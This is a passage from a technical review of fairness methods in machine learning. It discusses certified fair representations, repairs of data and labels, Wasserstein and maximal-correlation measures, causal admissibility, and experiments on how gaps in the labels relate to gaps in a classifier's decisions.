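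On American health insurance records, with age as the sensitive attribute, one FARE encoder led to a classifier with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2 points, against a certified limit of 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same encoded data, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had much larger gaps than the first, but all stayed below the limit.

The certificates can be too loose to be useful. The same researchers also predicted five other health conditions. For encoders with a measured gap of at most 20 points, the certified limits ranged from 48 to 73 points. For encoders with a measured gap of at most 5 points, the limits ranged from 12 to 57. More records tighten the limits by reducing the uncertainty in each cell.

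*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap and the required confidence. FRG trains an encoder and an adversary on most of the training data, then calculates a confidence limit for the adversary's gap on the rest. If the limit exceeds the largest acceptable gap, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder on the same records, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

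FRG and six other methods were trained 20 times on each of three datasets, with a required confidence of 90%. FRG stayed within the chosen gap in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. Several of the other methods met the requirement on the validation records used to tune them but often failed on new records. FARE also stayed within the chosen gaps, but the limits it certified were often several times larger than those gaps.

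These results are encouraging, but 20 runs is a small sample for checking a failure rate of 10%. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would have about a one-in-five chance of failing at most twice in 20 runs. FRG's guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice the adversary is a trained model. The held-out records protect against chance but not against a weak adversary, so FRG does not provide the kind of certificate that FARE does.

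### The cost in accuracy

Zhao and Gordon's inequality shows that when label rates differ between groups, any classifier with statistical parity must have some minimum error. Feature repair can cause more error than this minimum because it removes information about the group whether or not a classifier would have used it.

del Barrio and colleagues limit the extra error of the best classifier on fully repaired features, compared with the best one that uses both the original features and the group:

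extra error ≤ 2√2 · K · √(average squared distance that the repair moves people).

Here K is the most the score can change per unit of change in the features. In the earlier exam example, the repair moved everyone's mark by 5. If one mark changes the score by at most one percentage point, the repair adds at most 14 percentage points to the error rate. Choosing the barycenter as the target minimizes this limit, though the actual increase in error may be much lower for any target.

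The measured loss of accuracy varies widely. Feldman and colleagues averaged the accuracy for people with positive labels and people with negative labels, so that guessing scores 50%. Fully repairing the Adult data lowered this average from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, where the sensitive attribute was age, it fell from about 72% to 50%, so the repaired features predicted credit risk no better than guessing. These figures exclude features without a natural order, which their method cannot repair.

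### Tasks and populations that nobody has seen

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no one can prepare a fair representation once and use it for many tasks without knowing the data on which people will judge fairness. Such reuse is the appeal of fair representations.

Statistical parity can fail when the population changes, because features that are independent of the sensitive attribute in one population may depend on it in another. Suppose an encoder does not use the sensitive attribute and keeps only whether someone has a degree. In the training population, half of each group has a degree, so d is zero. Among applicants to a particular university, 30% of one group and 70% of the other might have one, and d is then 40 points. The same can happen with any encoder that does not give everyone the same output.

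Equalized odds can fail even if the population stays the same, because it depends on the labels. In the earlier table, half of each group had a degree, but degrees predicted the label in only one group. For another task, degrees might predict the label equally well in both groups. The encoder's output is the same for both tasks, so only the labels determine whether accepting people with degrees satisfies equalized odds. To guarantee equalized odds, a designer therefore needs the task's labels as well as the features.

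These results are consistent with the certificates. FARE's limit holds for every classifier and every task, but only for statistical parity and only in the population its records came from. *Impossibility results for fair representations* gives a similar explanation for the many positive results in the literature, which is that the people designing the representations nearly always had access to the relevant data.

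### Repairing data for one task

If the data has only one intended use, removing all information about the sensitive attribute may be unnecessary. In the earlier loan example, a classifier that uses only savings already accepts men and women at the same rate, but full independence would still require changing the occupation data.

Sohn and colleagues make this argument with maximal correlation, also called Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation. It is the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the sensitive attribute:

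ρ(X, A) = sup E[f(X) · g(A)],

where f(X) and g(A) must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is 0 only if X and A are independent, and 1 if the features reveal the attribute exactly. For the two coins, it is 0 for each coin but 1 for the pair. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, it is the ordinary correlation without its sign:

ρ(Ŷ, A) = parity gap × √[P(A=1) · P(A=0) / (P(Ŷ=1) · P(Ŷ=0))].

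If the groups are the same size and the classifier accepts half of all people, the maximal correlation equals the parity gap.

Their Proposition 1 is that for any function u of the features,

ρ(u(X), A) ≤ ρ(X, A).

A classifier's output is a function of the features, so it cannot be more strongly related to the attribute than the features are. Requiring ρ(X, A) to be small therefore restricts the data at least as much as requiring ρ(h(X), A) to be small for one classifier h. The proposition doesn't show how much accuracy is lost unnecessarily under the stronger requirement, which depends on the data. But the extra restriction protects against users who predict something else or deliberately discriminate.

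Their alternative trains a transformation of the data together with an "upstream" classifier. The classifier simply learns to predict the transformed labels as well as possible. The transformation minimises

prediction loss + λ · ρ(classifier's output, A),

subject to limits on how far it may change the features (δ_X) and the labels (δ_Y). A higher λ puts more weight on fairness. In practice, another neural network estimates the correlation. If that network is too weak, the estimate is too low, just as with a weak adversary.

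### What carries over to other people's classifiers

In their Theorem 2, Sohn and colleagues give a lower limit on the fairness gain of a "downstream" classifier, which a user trains on the transformed data:

I_k ≥ I − U_k − D − C/λ.

- I and I_k are the reductions in the maximal correlation between predictions and the sensitive attribute, for the upstream classifier and for downstream classifier k.
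- U_k is how much higher that correlation was for the upstream classifier than for the downstream one on the original data.
- D = √(2 − 2ρ) measures how much the two classifiers disagree on the transformed data, with ρ the maximal correlation between their predictions.
- C grows with the permitted changes to features and labels, and with how much worse the downstream classifier fits the original data.

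The theorem rests on three main assumptions. The upstream model must be flexible enough to represent every downstream model, which is why it is a large neural network. The models and the loss must be Lipschitz, so a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited amount. This rules out decision trees, whose output jumps at each split. Finally, new people's features must go through the same transformation, which uses their group membership.

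The guarantee is weak even if all this holds. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and both classifiers accept half of the people but disagree about only 2% of them. Their predictions then have a correlation of 0.96, which makes D about 0.28. Even if U_k and C are zero, the theorem guarantees a downstream improvement only if the upstream gap falls by more than about 28 percentage points, and many real classifiers have a smaller gap than that.

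Simple counting gives a tighter limit. If two classifiers disagree about 2% of each group, their parity gaps differ by at most 4 percentage points. The theorem is more useful for identifying what matters than for certifying a dataset. As with label repair, the accuracy of the users' classifiers matters, because two models that both predict the transformed labels well cannot disagree much.

Sohn and colleagues tested five types of downstream classifier on Adult and on two US census datasets on employment and public health insurance. Their method generally gave a slightly better balance of accuracy and fairness than reweighting and three other ways of repairing data. Adding a fairness penalty to the classifier's training did slightly better still. Leaving out boosted decision trees usually made fairness vary less between downstream classifiers, which fits the Lipschitz assumption.

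On the insurance data, they also compared repairs with and without changes to the labels. Changing the labels made the downstream models' fairness more consistent and raised a neural network's AUC from 0.72 to 0.80 at the strictest limit on feature changes. But they measured this AUC against the changed labels, so the increase may only mean that those labels were easier to predict. They acknowledge that training on changed labels tends to worsen predictions of the real ones.

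The clearest evidence for their approach comes from photographs of celebrities, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For statistical parity, the classifier predicted whether a person was smiling:

| Permitted change to the images (δ_X) | Men classified as smiling | Women classified as smiling | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53.1% | 13.4 points |
| 0.007 | 40.3% | 52.3% | 12.0 points |
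| 0.010 | 42.7% | 51.1% | 8.4 points |

The transformation made men in the images smile more and women smile less. In the equalized odds test, the classifier predicted blond hair, and the transformation made men's hair lighter and women's darker. The gap in true positive rates fell from 28 percentage points to 14 at the largest permitted change.

They then trained a network half the size on the images altered for equalized odds and compared their method with FAAP, an earlier method that alters images to suit one fixed classifier. Their unfairness score is the sum of relative differences between groups' rates, not the equalized odds gap. The small network scored 0.34 on the original images. Their method lowered this by 0.23 at both levels of change, while the AUC fell by no more than 0.01. FAAP made the upstream classifier fairer but didn't improve the small network at either level, so altering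 images to make one classifier fairer may not make another one fairer.

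## Which training distributions make the best classifier fair?

Making the features independent of the sensitive attribute limits every classifier, including one designed to discriminate. But most users only want an accurate classifier, and the most accurate one accepts people whose scores exceed a threshold. To make that classifier fair, it is enough for the scores to have the same distribution in every group.

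### Equal score distributions

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) calls this condition strong demographic parity. Every group then has the same share of people above any threshold, so the statistical parity gap is zero at all thresholds. Conversely, if the gap is zero at all thresholds, every group has the same distribution, because the shares above all thresholds determine the distribution.

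Having equal score distributions across groups is a stronger condition than label independence. When an exact score uses the group, its average within each group is that group's label rate, so equal score distributions imply a label gap of zero. They don't require the groups to have the same feature distribution. In the earlier exam example with balanced labels, men and women had very different marks, but scores based on both sex and mark had the same distribution in each group, while attribute-blind scores did not. The condition therefore has to hold for the scores that a particular classifier can compute. Feature independence guarantees it for attribute-blind scores, but not for scores that also use the group.

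The Wasserstein-1 distance measures how far apart two score distributions are. It is the smallest average distance that one group's scores would have to move to reproduce the other group's distribution. Jiang and colleagues prove that it equals the parity gap averaged over all thresholds:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |P(S>τ | A=1) − P(S>τ | A=0)| dτ,

where S is the score and τ is the threshold. The cheapest way to move the scores pairs people who have the same rank in their groups. A score that moves from 40% to 60% crosses every threshold in between. Adding up the distances moved therefore gives the same total as adding up, threshold by threshold, the share of people who have to cross.

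The earlier example of 200 people, with balanced labels and degrees as the only feature, shows how this works. The scores here use group membership.

| Threshold | Group one accepted | Group two accepted | Group one minus group two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 29% | 100% | 70% | +30 points |
| 29% to 71% | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| 71% to 100% | 30% | 0% | +30 points |

The differences in the last column average to zero when weighted by the width of each range. This always happens when the labels are balanced and the scores are exact and use the group, because a group's acceptance rate, averaged over all thresholds, equals its average score, which equals its label rate. Balanced labels therefore ensure only that gaps in one direction offset gaps in the other across thresholds.

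The average absolute gap for the 200 people is 34 points. Taking absolute values can't make an average smaller, so for exact scores that use the group, the Wasserstein distance is at least the label gap. The two are equal if no threshold reverses which group has the higher acceptance rate.

*AdapFair* (2024) also measures unfairness with a Wasserstein distance, partly because it remains well defined when the groups' scores do not overlap. But the gap at a single threshold can be large even when the distance is small. In the 51% example, the distance is under 4 points, while the gap at a threshold of one half is 96 points. A distance of 4 points only guarantees that at most 8% of thresholds have a gap of 50 points or more.

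### Ideal distributions

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, turn the condition into a goal for repairing data. They call a distribution ideal for a fairness measure if the best classifier has a gap of zero whatever the costs of the two kinds of error. These costs determine the threshold:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

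If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, the best threshold is 75%. Users of an ideal dataset can weight the two errors as they choose, as long as they predict the same label and train something close to the best classifier. Because of this restriction, the definition avoids the impossibility results for representations meant to serve many tasks.

A distribution is ideal for statistical parity exactly when the groups have equal score distributions. Equal opportunity requires the score distributions to match among people with positive labels, which is nearly the same condition. If a share f(s) of a group has score s, that score makes up a share s · f(s) / p of the group's positive labels, where p is the group's rate of positive labels. When these shares of positive labels match across groups, the values of f(s) are proportional across groups, and they must be equal because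 each group's values of f(s) add up to 100%. Statistical parity and equalized odds then hold too.

People with a score of exactly zero are an exception, because they never have positive labels. Suppose 40% of one group and 80% of another have a score of 75%, and everyone else has a score of zero. The true positive rates match at every threshold, even though 30% of the first group and 60% of the second have positive labels.

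For a single feature that follows a bell curve within each combination of group and label, Sharma and colleagues prove that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity if the groups have:

- the same label rate,
- the same distance between the averages for positive and negative labels, measured in standard deviations of the positive-label curve,
- the same ratio between the standard deviations of the two curves.

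They state that these conditions are also necessary. That is slightly too strong, because reversing the feature's direction in one group changes the sign of the distance but not the distribution of scores. Kamiran and Calders's weights equalize only the label rates, so Sharma and colleagues describe their own method as a possible second stage that changes the features.

### Finding the nearest ideal distribution

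Many distributions are ideal, including useless ones in which the features are uninformative. Sharma and colleagues look for the one closest to the original data in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The general problem is intractable. For bell curves, it becomes a search over averages and standard deviations, and the answer has a formula if there is one feature and only the disadvantaged group's data may change.

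An earlier example had two groups with a label rate of 75% and features of different quality. When the groups are equal in size, applying the formula changes only group two's data, because its features are less informative.

| | Group one | Group two, original | Group two, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average feature, positive labels | 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Average feature, negative labels | 0 | 0 | −0.84 |
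| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share accepted by the best classifier | 79% | 99% | 79% |
| Its error rate | 13% | 25% | 13% |

On the changed data, all the gaps are zero and group two's error rate is half what it was. The lower error rate applies only to the edited data, because editing a training set doesn't make real people's features more informative. On the original population, the new classifier accepts 80% of group two, so the parity gap falls from 20 points to about 1. But its error rate in group two rises from 25% to 29%, and the gap in true positive rates grows from 5 points to 10.

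Changing both groups requires a smaller total change, with a divergence of 0.046 instead of 0.078. Both distances then become about 1.3 standard deviations, which makes group one's features less informative.

Sharma and colleagues also give a bound for the original population:

equal opportunity gap ≤ √(8 · KL divergence).

In the example, the bound is 79 points, far above the actual gap of 10. The bound is wrong for small groups. If group two were 0.5% of the population, the divergence would fall to 0.0008 and the bound to 8 points, but the actual gap would still be 10. The overall divergence weights each group's change by the group's size, but a group's true positive rate does not depend on its size. A correct bound has to use the divergence among the people with positive labels in each group.

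Dutta and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2020. They suggested finding the nearest distribution whose features distinguish positive from negative labels equally well in both groups, as measured by Chernoff information. Sharma and colleagues object that nobody knows an efficient way to solve that problem, and that equal Chernoff information does not readily translate into parity or equal opportunity.

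Their own experiments cover text as well as tables of records. They took the internal representations that the language model Llama 2 produced for short biographies, altered them towards an ideal distribution, and trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. The gap between men's and women's true positive rates shrank for every profession, and in many cases the method matched or beat two earlier ways of altering representations. All the methods were 77% to 79% accurate.

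These results are promising, but the alteration is different for each combination of profession and gender, so applying it to a new biography would require knowing the profession that the classifier is supposed to predict. In another test, a method for making a language model's film reviews more joyful worked less well for horror films than for comedies. A moderate adjustment to address this helped with the horror reviews, but a large one made the method less effective.

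### Resampling to get the fair classifier you want

An ideal distribution has to work for every threshold, but a weaker condition is enough for someone who will use only one. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) starts with the most accurate classifier that satisfies a chosen fairness limit on the original population. It then constructs training data for which training without a fairness constraint leads to that classifier.

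For statistical parity, the most accurate fair classifier uses a different threshold for each group:

H₁ = 1/2 + t / (2 · P(A=1))  and  H₀ = 1/2 − t / (2 · P(A=0)).

The number t is the value closest to zero that brings the gap within the limit. To build the training data, Zeng and colleagues multiply the share of positive labels in group a by 1 − Hₐ and the share of negative labels by Hₐ. They don't change the mix of features within each combination of group and label. This multiplies the odds of a positive label, η / (1 − η), by (1 − Hₐ) / Hₐ for everyone in group a. The new score exceeds one half exactly when the old score exceeds Hₐ, so the usual threshold on the new data gives the same decisions as the fair thresholds on the old data.

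In the bell-curve example, where 75% of each group have positive labels, parity requires thresholds of 34% for group one and 66% for group two:

| | Label rate in group one | Label rate in group two | Label gap in training data | Classifier's parity gap in the original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 75% | 75% | 0 | 20 points |
| Fair resampling | 85% | 61% | 24 points | 0 |

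The data that makes the best classifier fair therefore has a large label gap, while the data with no gap makes it unfair. The resampling compensates for the classifier's tendency to give nearly everyone in group two the more common label. It raises the overall error rate from 18.8% to 20.8%, the lowest rate any classifier can achieve with parity in this example.

The theorem avoids the problem of unrepaired data because it is about the original population. It assumes that no noticeable share of people have scores exactly at a threshold. The 200 people with or without degrees violate this assumption, so a fair classifier for them has to randomise some decisions to do better than accepting everyone or no one. The classifier also has to know each applicant's group, because the resampling gives groups different thresholds. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best fair classifier for the attribute-blind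 case, where the threshold depends on how strongly a person's features indicate their group.

In practice, the algorithm resamples the data, trains a classifier, measures its gap on the original records and adjusts t until the gap is close to the target. The fairness therefore comes partly from testing a particular classifier, so the same dataset may not produce a fair classifier when used with a learning algorithm that estimates scores differently.

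In a simulation with 10,000 training records, classifiers trained for exact parity had an average gap of 1.3 points on new records and an accuracy of 72.2%, compared with a theoretical best of 72.7%. Adjusting the thresholds directly after training gave the same figures. On the Adult income data, Zeng and colleagues trained neural networks with target gaps of 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 points, and the average gaps over 50 runs were 0.8, 3.8, 7.5, 12.1 and 15.4 points.

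### Treating the bias as an error in the labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019) justify the same kind of weights differently in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that someone distorted a set of fair labels, and they try to recover the fair ones, whereas Zeng and colleagues treat the original labels as correct and count every departure from them as an error.

They assume that the true label probabilities satisfy the fairness criterion, and that the recorded probabilities are as close to the true ones, in KL divergence, as the amount of bias in the data allows. For statistical parity, this implies that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the factor is one half, true probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20% become 67%, 33% and 11%.

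To undo this, Jiang and Nachum give positive labels in a group a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and negative labels a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ), where e^λ reverses the factor. Their first theorem shows that training with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that the mix of people's features changes slightly. They prefer weights to relabelling partly because altered labels might legally count as falsified data.

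The assumption about the bias is restrictive because a true probability of 100% stays at 100% whatever the factor, so a biased employer could never overlook an obviously qualified candidate. In Blum and Stangl's model, where positive labels flip at random, such a candidate can easily get a negative label.

Even if the assumption holds, recovering the true probabilities does not make thresholded decisions fair. Jiang and Nachum call a label function fair if its average probability is the same in every group, which is label independence. By this definition, the bell-curve example has no bias to correct, so the weights would be equal and the classifier would keep its 20-point gap.

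Under a second theorem, the learned function approaches the true one as the number of records n grows, but the error bound shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2D)), where D is the number of features. With 10 features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many records. Convergence can be faster if the features vary along only a few underlying dimensions.

To find λ, the algorithm repeatedly trains a classifier, measures how much its predictions violate the fairness criterion, and adjusts the weights. Jiang and Nachum tested it with logistic regression. In the results below, a violation is a difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate.

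| Dataset | Group known at decision time? | Violation before → after (points) | Error rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | 11.7 → 0.4 | 14.2% → 16.5% |
| Adult | No | 11.1 → 3.3 | 14.2% → 17.4% |
| COMPAS | Yes | 20.5 → 1.6 | 31.5% → 35.4% |
| COMPAS | No | 13.6 → 2.6 | 31.2% → 42.6% |
| Communities and Crime | Yes | 42.1 → 1.1 | 11.6% → 30.1% |

The method reduced the violations in every row, but it also reduced accuracy, sometimes by a lot. In the Communities and Crime data, about 30% of communities count as having high crime, so a classifier that never predicted high crime would also have an error rate of about 30%.

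These error rates use the recorded labels, which the method assumes are wrong. Jiang and Nachum also tested the method on handwritten digits, where the correct labels were known. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" at random. Ordinary training then gave an accuracy of 88.2% on correct labels, and training with their weights raised it to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% from training on correct labels. The random changes did not follow their model of bias, so the method can tolerate some departures from it. But they gave the algorithm the true frequency of the digit 2, and an employer with biased hiring records does not know the true proportion of applicants who are qualified.

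### Allowing some causes of a gap

Some gaps between groups may be acceptable. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates, and admission rates within departments slightly favoured women. *Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the user name admissible attributes, such as department, through which sex may affect the outcome.

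A classifier is justifiably fair if changing someone's sex while holding the admissible attributes fixed does not change their chance of acceptance, no matter which other features, if any, are also held fixed. A classifier meets this definition if every causal path from sex to the decision passes through an admissible attribute. Salimi and colleagues' repair adds and removes records until the label is independent of the sensitive and inadmissible attributes among people with the same admissible attributes. The user doesn't have to supply a causal graph.

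On Adult, one version of the repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination and lowered accuracy by only 1%. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that the repairs reduced bias about as much as deleting the sensitive and inadmissible columns did, with much higher accuracy. The paper says accuracy was higher because the repairs made the label only approximately independent of those columns. If so, the classifiers still used some of the information that the repair was meant to make useless.

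*CausalPre* is designed to preserve more of the original data. In its example, employers hire men for manual work more often than equally strong women. A repair that enforces only the required independence could produce records in which all men are strong and all women are weak. *CausalPre* instead estimates what the data would look like if sex affected hiring only through strength, and keeps the real variation in strength within each sex. It builds this estimate from small sets of strongly related columns, because estimating all the columns together would take too much computation.

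### How demanding is the "reasonable" classifier assumption?

Both methods promise justifiable fairness only if the classifier is "reasonable". *CausalPre* defines this as reproducing the label probabilities in its training data:

P(Ŷ=1 | X=x) ≈ P(Y=1 | X=x).

Here x includes all the features the classifier receives. A thresholded classifier generally violates this condition. For people with a score of 70%, for example, its output differs from the label probability by 30 points. For the most accurate classifier, the average difference over all profiles equals its error rate, so if that classifier is 85% accurate, the average difference is 15 points. Unless the features almost determine the label, only a classifier like the lottery described earlier, which accepts people with a probability equal to their score, is reasonable in this sense.

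Justifiable fairness does not require the full assumption. After an exact repair, the score depends only on the admissible attributes, and so does any decision made by thresholding it. The most accurate classifier therefore remains justifiably fair, even for applicants with unrepaired records.

But the threshold can greatly enlarge a gap that the user considers justified. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 40%, with no difference between men and women in either. If 70% of men and 30% of women apply to the first department, the label rates are 54% and 46%. A lottery based on the scores keeps this 8-point gap. A classifier with a threshold of one half accepts everyone who applies to the first department and nobody else, so the gap becomes 40 points. Both satisfy justifiable fairness because department is admissible, but someone who accepted the 8-point gap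 might not accept the 40-point one.

An approximate repair is riskier because, if the classifier has access to people's sex, a threshold can turn a 2-point difference in label rates within a department into a 100-point gap in decisions, as in the earlier hiring example. An organisation that relies on one should therefore compare the classifier's decisions for men and women with the same admissible attributes.

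## How closely do the two gaps track each other in experiments?

In theory, a classifier trained on balanced labels can have any gap from zero up to the sum of its two groups' error rates. Experiments can show where in that range ordinary learning algorithms usually fall. But few studies measure both the label gap and the classifier's gap, and even fewer vary the label gap while holding everything else fixed.

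### Several repairs with the same label gap

Kamiran and Calders tested five repairs of the Adult income data with five learners. The repairs were reweighting, uniform resampling, preferential sampling and two versions of relabelling. The learners were naive Bayes, a decision tree and three nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the majority label among the 1, 3 or 7 most similar training records. Kamiran and Calders split the records into ten parts, repaired and trained on nine, tested on the unmodified tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

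Deleting the sensitive attribute made no real difference on Adult. It lowered a decision tree's gap by only about 2 points on German credit records (from 11.1 to 9.3) and on crime data for American communities (from 40.1 to 38.1). Deleting the features most correlated with the attribute as well lowered the gap further but reduced accuracy.

Preferential sampling worked much better on Adult. It reduced the gap of the classifier with 7 neighbours from 17.9 points to 0.1, and the decision tree's gap from 16.5 points to 3.3. The tree's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, flipping the tree's predictions at random to get the same reduction in the gap would have lowered its accuracy by about 4 points. Preferential sampling probably lowered accuracy less because it mostly changed decisions about people the tree was unsure of.

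Relabelling and preferential sampling gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Reweighting and uniform resampling gave a worse balance, although reweighting kept accuracy high. The label gap can't explain this ranking, because all four repairs are designed to bring it to zero. Their results probably differ because they change different records. Relabelling and preferential sampling concentrate on people near the decision boundary, where a small change in the data can flip the outcome, while reweighting gives the same weight to everyone with the same group and label.

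The classifier's gap also depended on the learner. Kamiran and Calders relabelled the data and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers with 1 to 19 neighbours. Both the gap and the accuracy rose with the number of neighbours, although the gap stayed below 4 points. They conclude that pre-processing works best with "unstable" learners, whose predictions change easily when the training data changes.

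This fits the earlier comparison between lotteries and thresholds. Suppose 30% of the training records similar to a person have positive labels. A classifier that copies the single nearest record accepts that person about 30% of the time, as a lottery would. A majority vote among 19 such records accepts the person only about 3% of the time, nearly as a threshold would. Balance in the training labels carries over better to the decisions of the lottery-like classifier, but that classifier is less accurate.

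An unstable learner isn't enough by itself, however. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated population, relabelling removed only about half of a decision tree's gap.

### 1,600 training runs

Kamiran and Calders compared repaired data with unrepaired data. In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) examined whether the two gaps rise and fall together without any repairs. They used German credit records, COMPAS, Adult, bank marketing data and a survey of medical spending. Three of the five datasets had two sensitive attributes each, which made eight cases in total.

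For each case, they trained logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers. They repeated this 50 times, each time randomly assigning 75% of the data to training and 25% to testing. In every run, they measured the difference and the ratio between the groups' label rates in the training set, and the same two quantities for the predictions on the test set.

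The label gap varied only because chance put different records in the training set. To increase the variation, the researchers also trained on 60% of each training set, the smallest share that left accuracy roughly unchanged in most cases. On these smaller samples, the label and prediction gaps were mostly positively correlated. On the full training sets, the correlation was weak, and in the great majority of cases it fell as the sample grew.

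Shome and colleagues suggest that models with enough data learn to make fairer predictions despite biased labels. A simpler explanation is that the label gap hardly varies between large samples, so there is little variation for the classifier's gap to track. On Adult, the label gap in a random training set typically differs from its average by about 1.3 points when the sample is 10% of the training data, 0.4 points at 60% and 0.2 points at 100%. Random differences between test sets and between training runs can easily hide the effect of such small variations.

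Splitting one dataset into training and test sets also pushes the correlation down, because a split that puts more of the label gap in the training set leaves less of it in the test set. This could explain why some correlations were negative in the larger datasets. Shome and colleagues attribute those negative correlations to models correcting the bias.

They then trained classifiers on three features and added the others one at a time. The correlation mostly disappeared. The theory predicts this, because adding a feature can change a classifier's decisions but not the label gap. They recommend checking fairness both before and after training whenever the features change.

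Their advice to use the label gap as an easy early warning of a change in the data is reasonable, since a sudden jump in the gap deserves attention however the classifier behaves. But they also assume that a model cannot be biased against a group if its training data is unbiased, and the 200 people with and without degrees are a counterexample. Experiments on photographs had also already produced trained models that did not fit the assumption.

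### Balanced photographs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to recognise objects in photographs from the COCO dataset and activities in photographs from the imSitu dataset. Men and women appear with different objects and activities in the original data, so they removed photographs until each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

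They measured bias by how accurately a second network, the "attacker", could predict the gender of the person in a photograph. The attacker was given either the correct labels or the trained model's outputs, but never the photograph. Its data had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. F1 in the table is the recognition model's score, which is lowered by both missed and false detections.

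| Training data | Gender guessed from labels | Gender guessed from model outputs | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 53.8 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 42.9 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 40.1 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 33.9 |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels. On imSitu, it removed hardly any from the model's outputs.

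The balanced models were also less accurate, partly because balancing cut the COCO training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156. To account for this, Wang and colleagues randomly changed correct labels until the labels were only as accurate as the model, then let the attacker guess from them. The model's outputs still revealed more than the altered labels did, by 9.9 points before balancing and 10.4 after it on COCO, and by 20.5 and 21.6 points on imSitu.

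They suggest that unlabelled content in the photographs is the cause. Suppose equal numbers of men and women are cooking, but children often appear in the cooking scenes. The model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across all the photographs, the model will predict cooking too often for women. Here again, the features differ between groups even though the labels are balanced.

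The attacker's accuracy is related to a statistical parity gap but is not the same measure. By the earlier formula for the balanced error rate, a guessing accuracy of 75% means that some yes-or-no rule applied to the outputs accepts men and women at rates 50 percentage points apart. For the balanced imSitu labels, the corresponding gap is 8 points. But the attacker combines the outputs for all activities, so the gap for a single activity, such as cooking, may be much smaller.

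The comparison also favours the labels somewhat, because they are yes-or-no values, while the model's outputs are graded scores, which can contain more information about gender even when the final decisions would be the same. Wang and colleagues also tested all the models on photographs from the original collections, where men and women still do different things. The figures therefore don't show how much of the difference comes from unlabelled content.

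Training the model to hide gender from an adversary helped more than balancing did. Combining the two lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.9% on COCO and 57.5% on imSitu, and lowered F1 by about another 4 points. Small differences between models may be due to chance in training, as in Wang and Russakovsky's experiments.

### Deliberately biased training data

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added bias to the data themselves, so they knew exactly what a repair should undo. They applied the bias model of Blum and Stangl to Adult, COMPAS, German credit, bank marketing and a simulated dataset. They kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive records and, independently, of its negative records, which gave 100 combinations. In ten further settings, they flipped between 0% and 90% of the group's positive labels to negative.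 They trained every method five times in each of the 110 settings and tested it on records without added bias.

Many methods designed for fairness became less fair or less accurate as the bias grew. The added bias changed the results little for both pre-processing methods, Kamiran and Calders's reweighting and Jiang and Nachum's adaptive weights, but Jiang and Nachum's method generally had smaller gaps in error rates than reweighting did.

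Sharma and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why reweighting is stable when records are missing. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. Then for any classifier,

(α²/4) · loss on the original data ≤ reweighted loss on the biased data ≤ (4/α) · loss on the original data.

In the Adult dataset, women with high incomes are the smallest group and men with low incomes are the largest, so α is about 0.08. The reweighted loss can then be anywhere from about 1/600 to 49 times the original loss, a range too wide to explain stable results.

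A step in their proof explains this better. Deleting records at random among those with the same group and label doesn't change their mix of features, and the weights bring the label gap back to zero however many records are missing. Apart from chance variation, the weighted datasets therefore differ only in the overall shares of each group and each label, so they should produce similar classifiers. This reasoning doesn't cover flipped labels, which change the mix of features among the group's negative records.

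Logistic regression with no repair was also fairly stable, and often fairer than methods designed for fairness. On Adult, flipping 90% of women's positive labels raises the label gap from about 20 points to 30, so a classifier that tracked this gap closely should have changed noticeably. This evidence is only indirect, because the main charts show error rates and equalized odds, not the statistical parity gap.

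Sharma and colleagues could also have used the experiment to separate the effect of group size from that of the label gap, but they did not. When the same share of a group's positive and negative records is missing, the group shrinks but its label rate stays the same.

### Models that learn from examples in the prompt

Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn general patterns in advance from a large number of tables. A user gives such a model labelled records as examples, and it predicts the labels of new records without further training. For these models, repairing the training data means choosing or changing the examples. TabPFN, one of the best known, was trained on millions of artificial tables.

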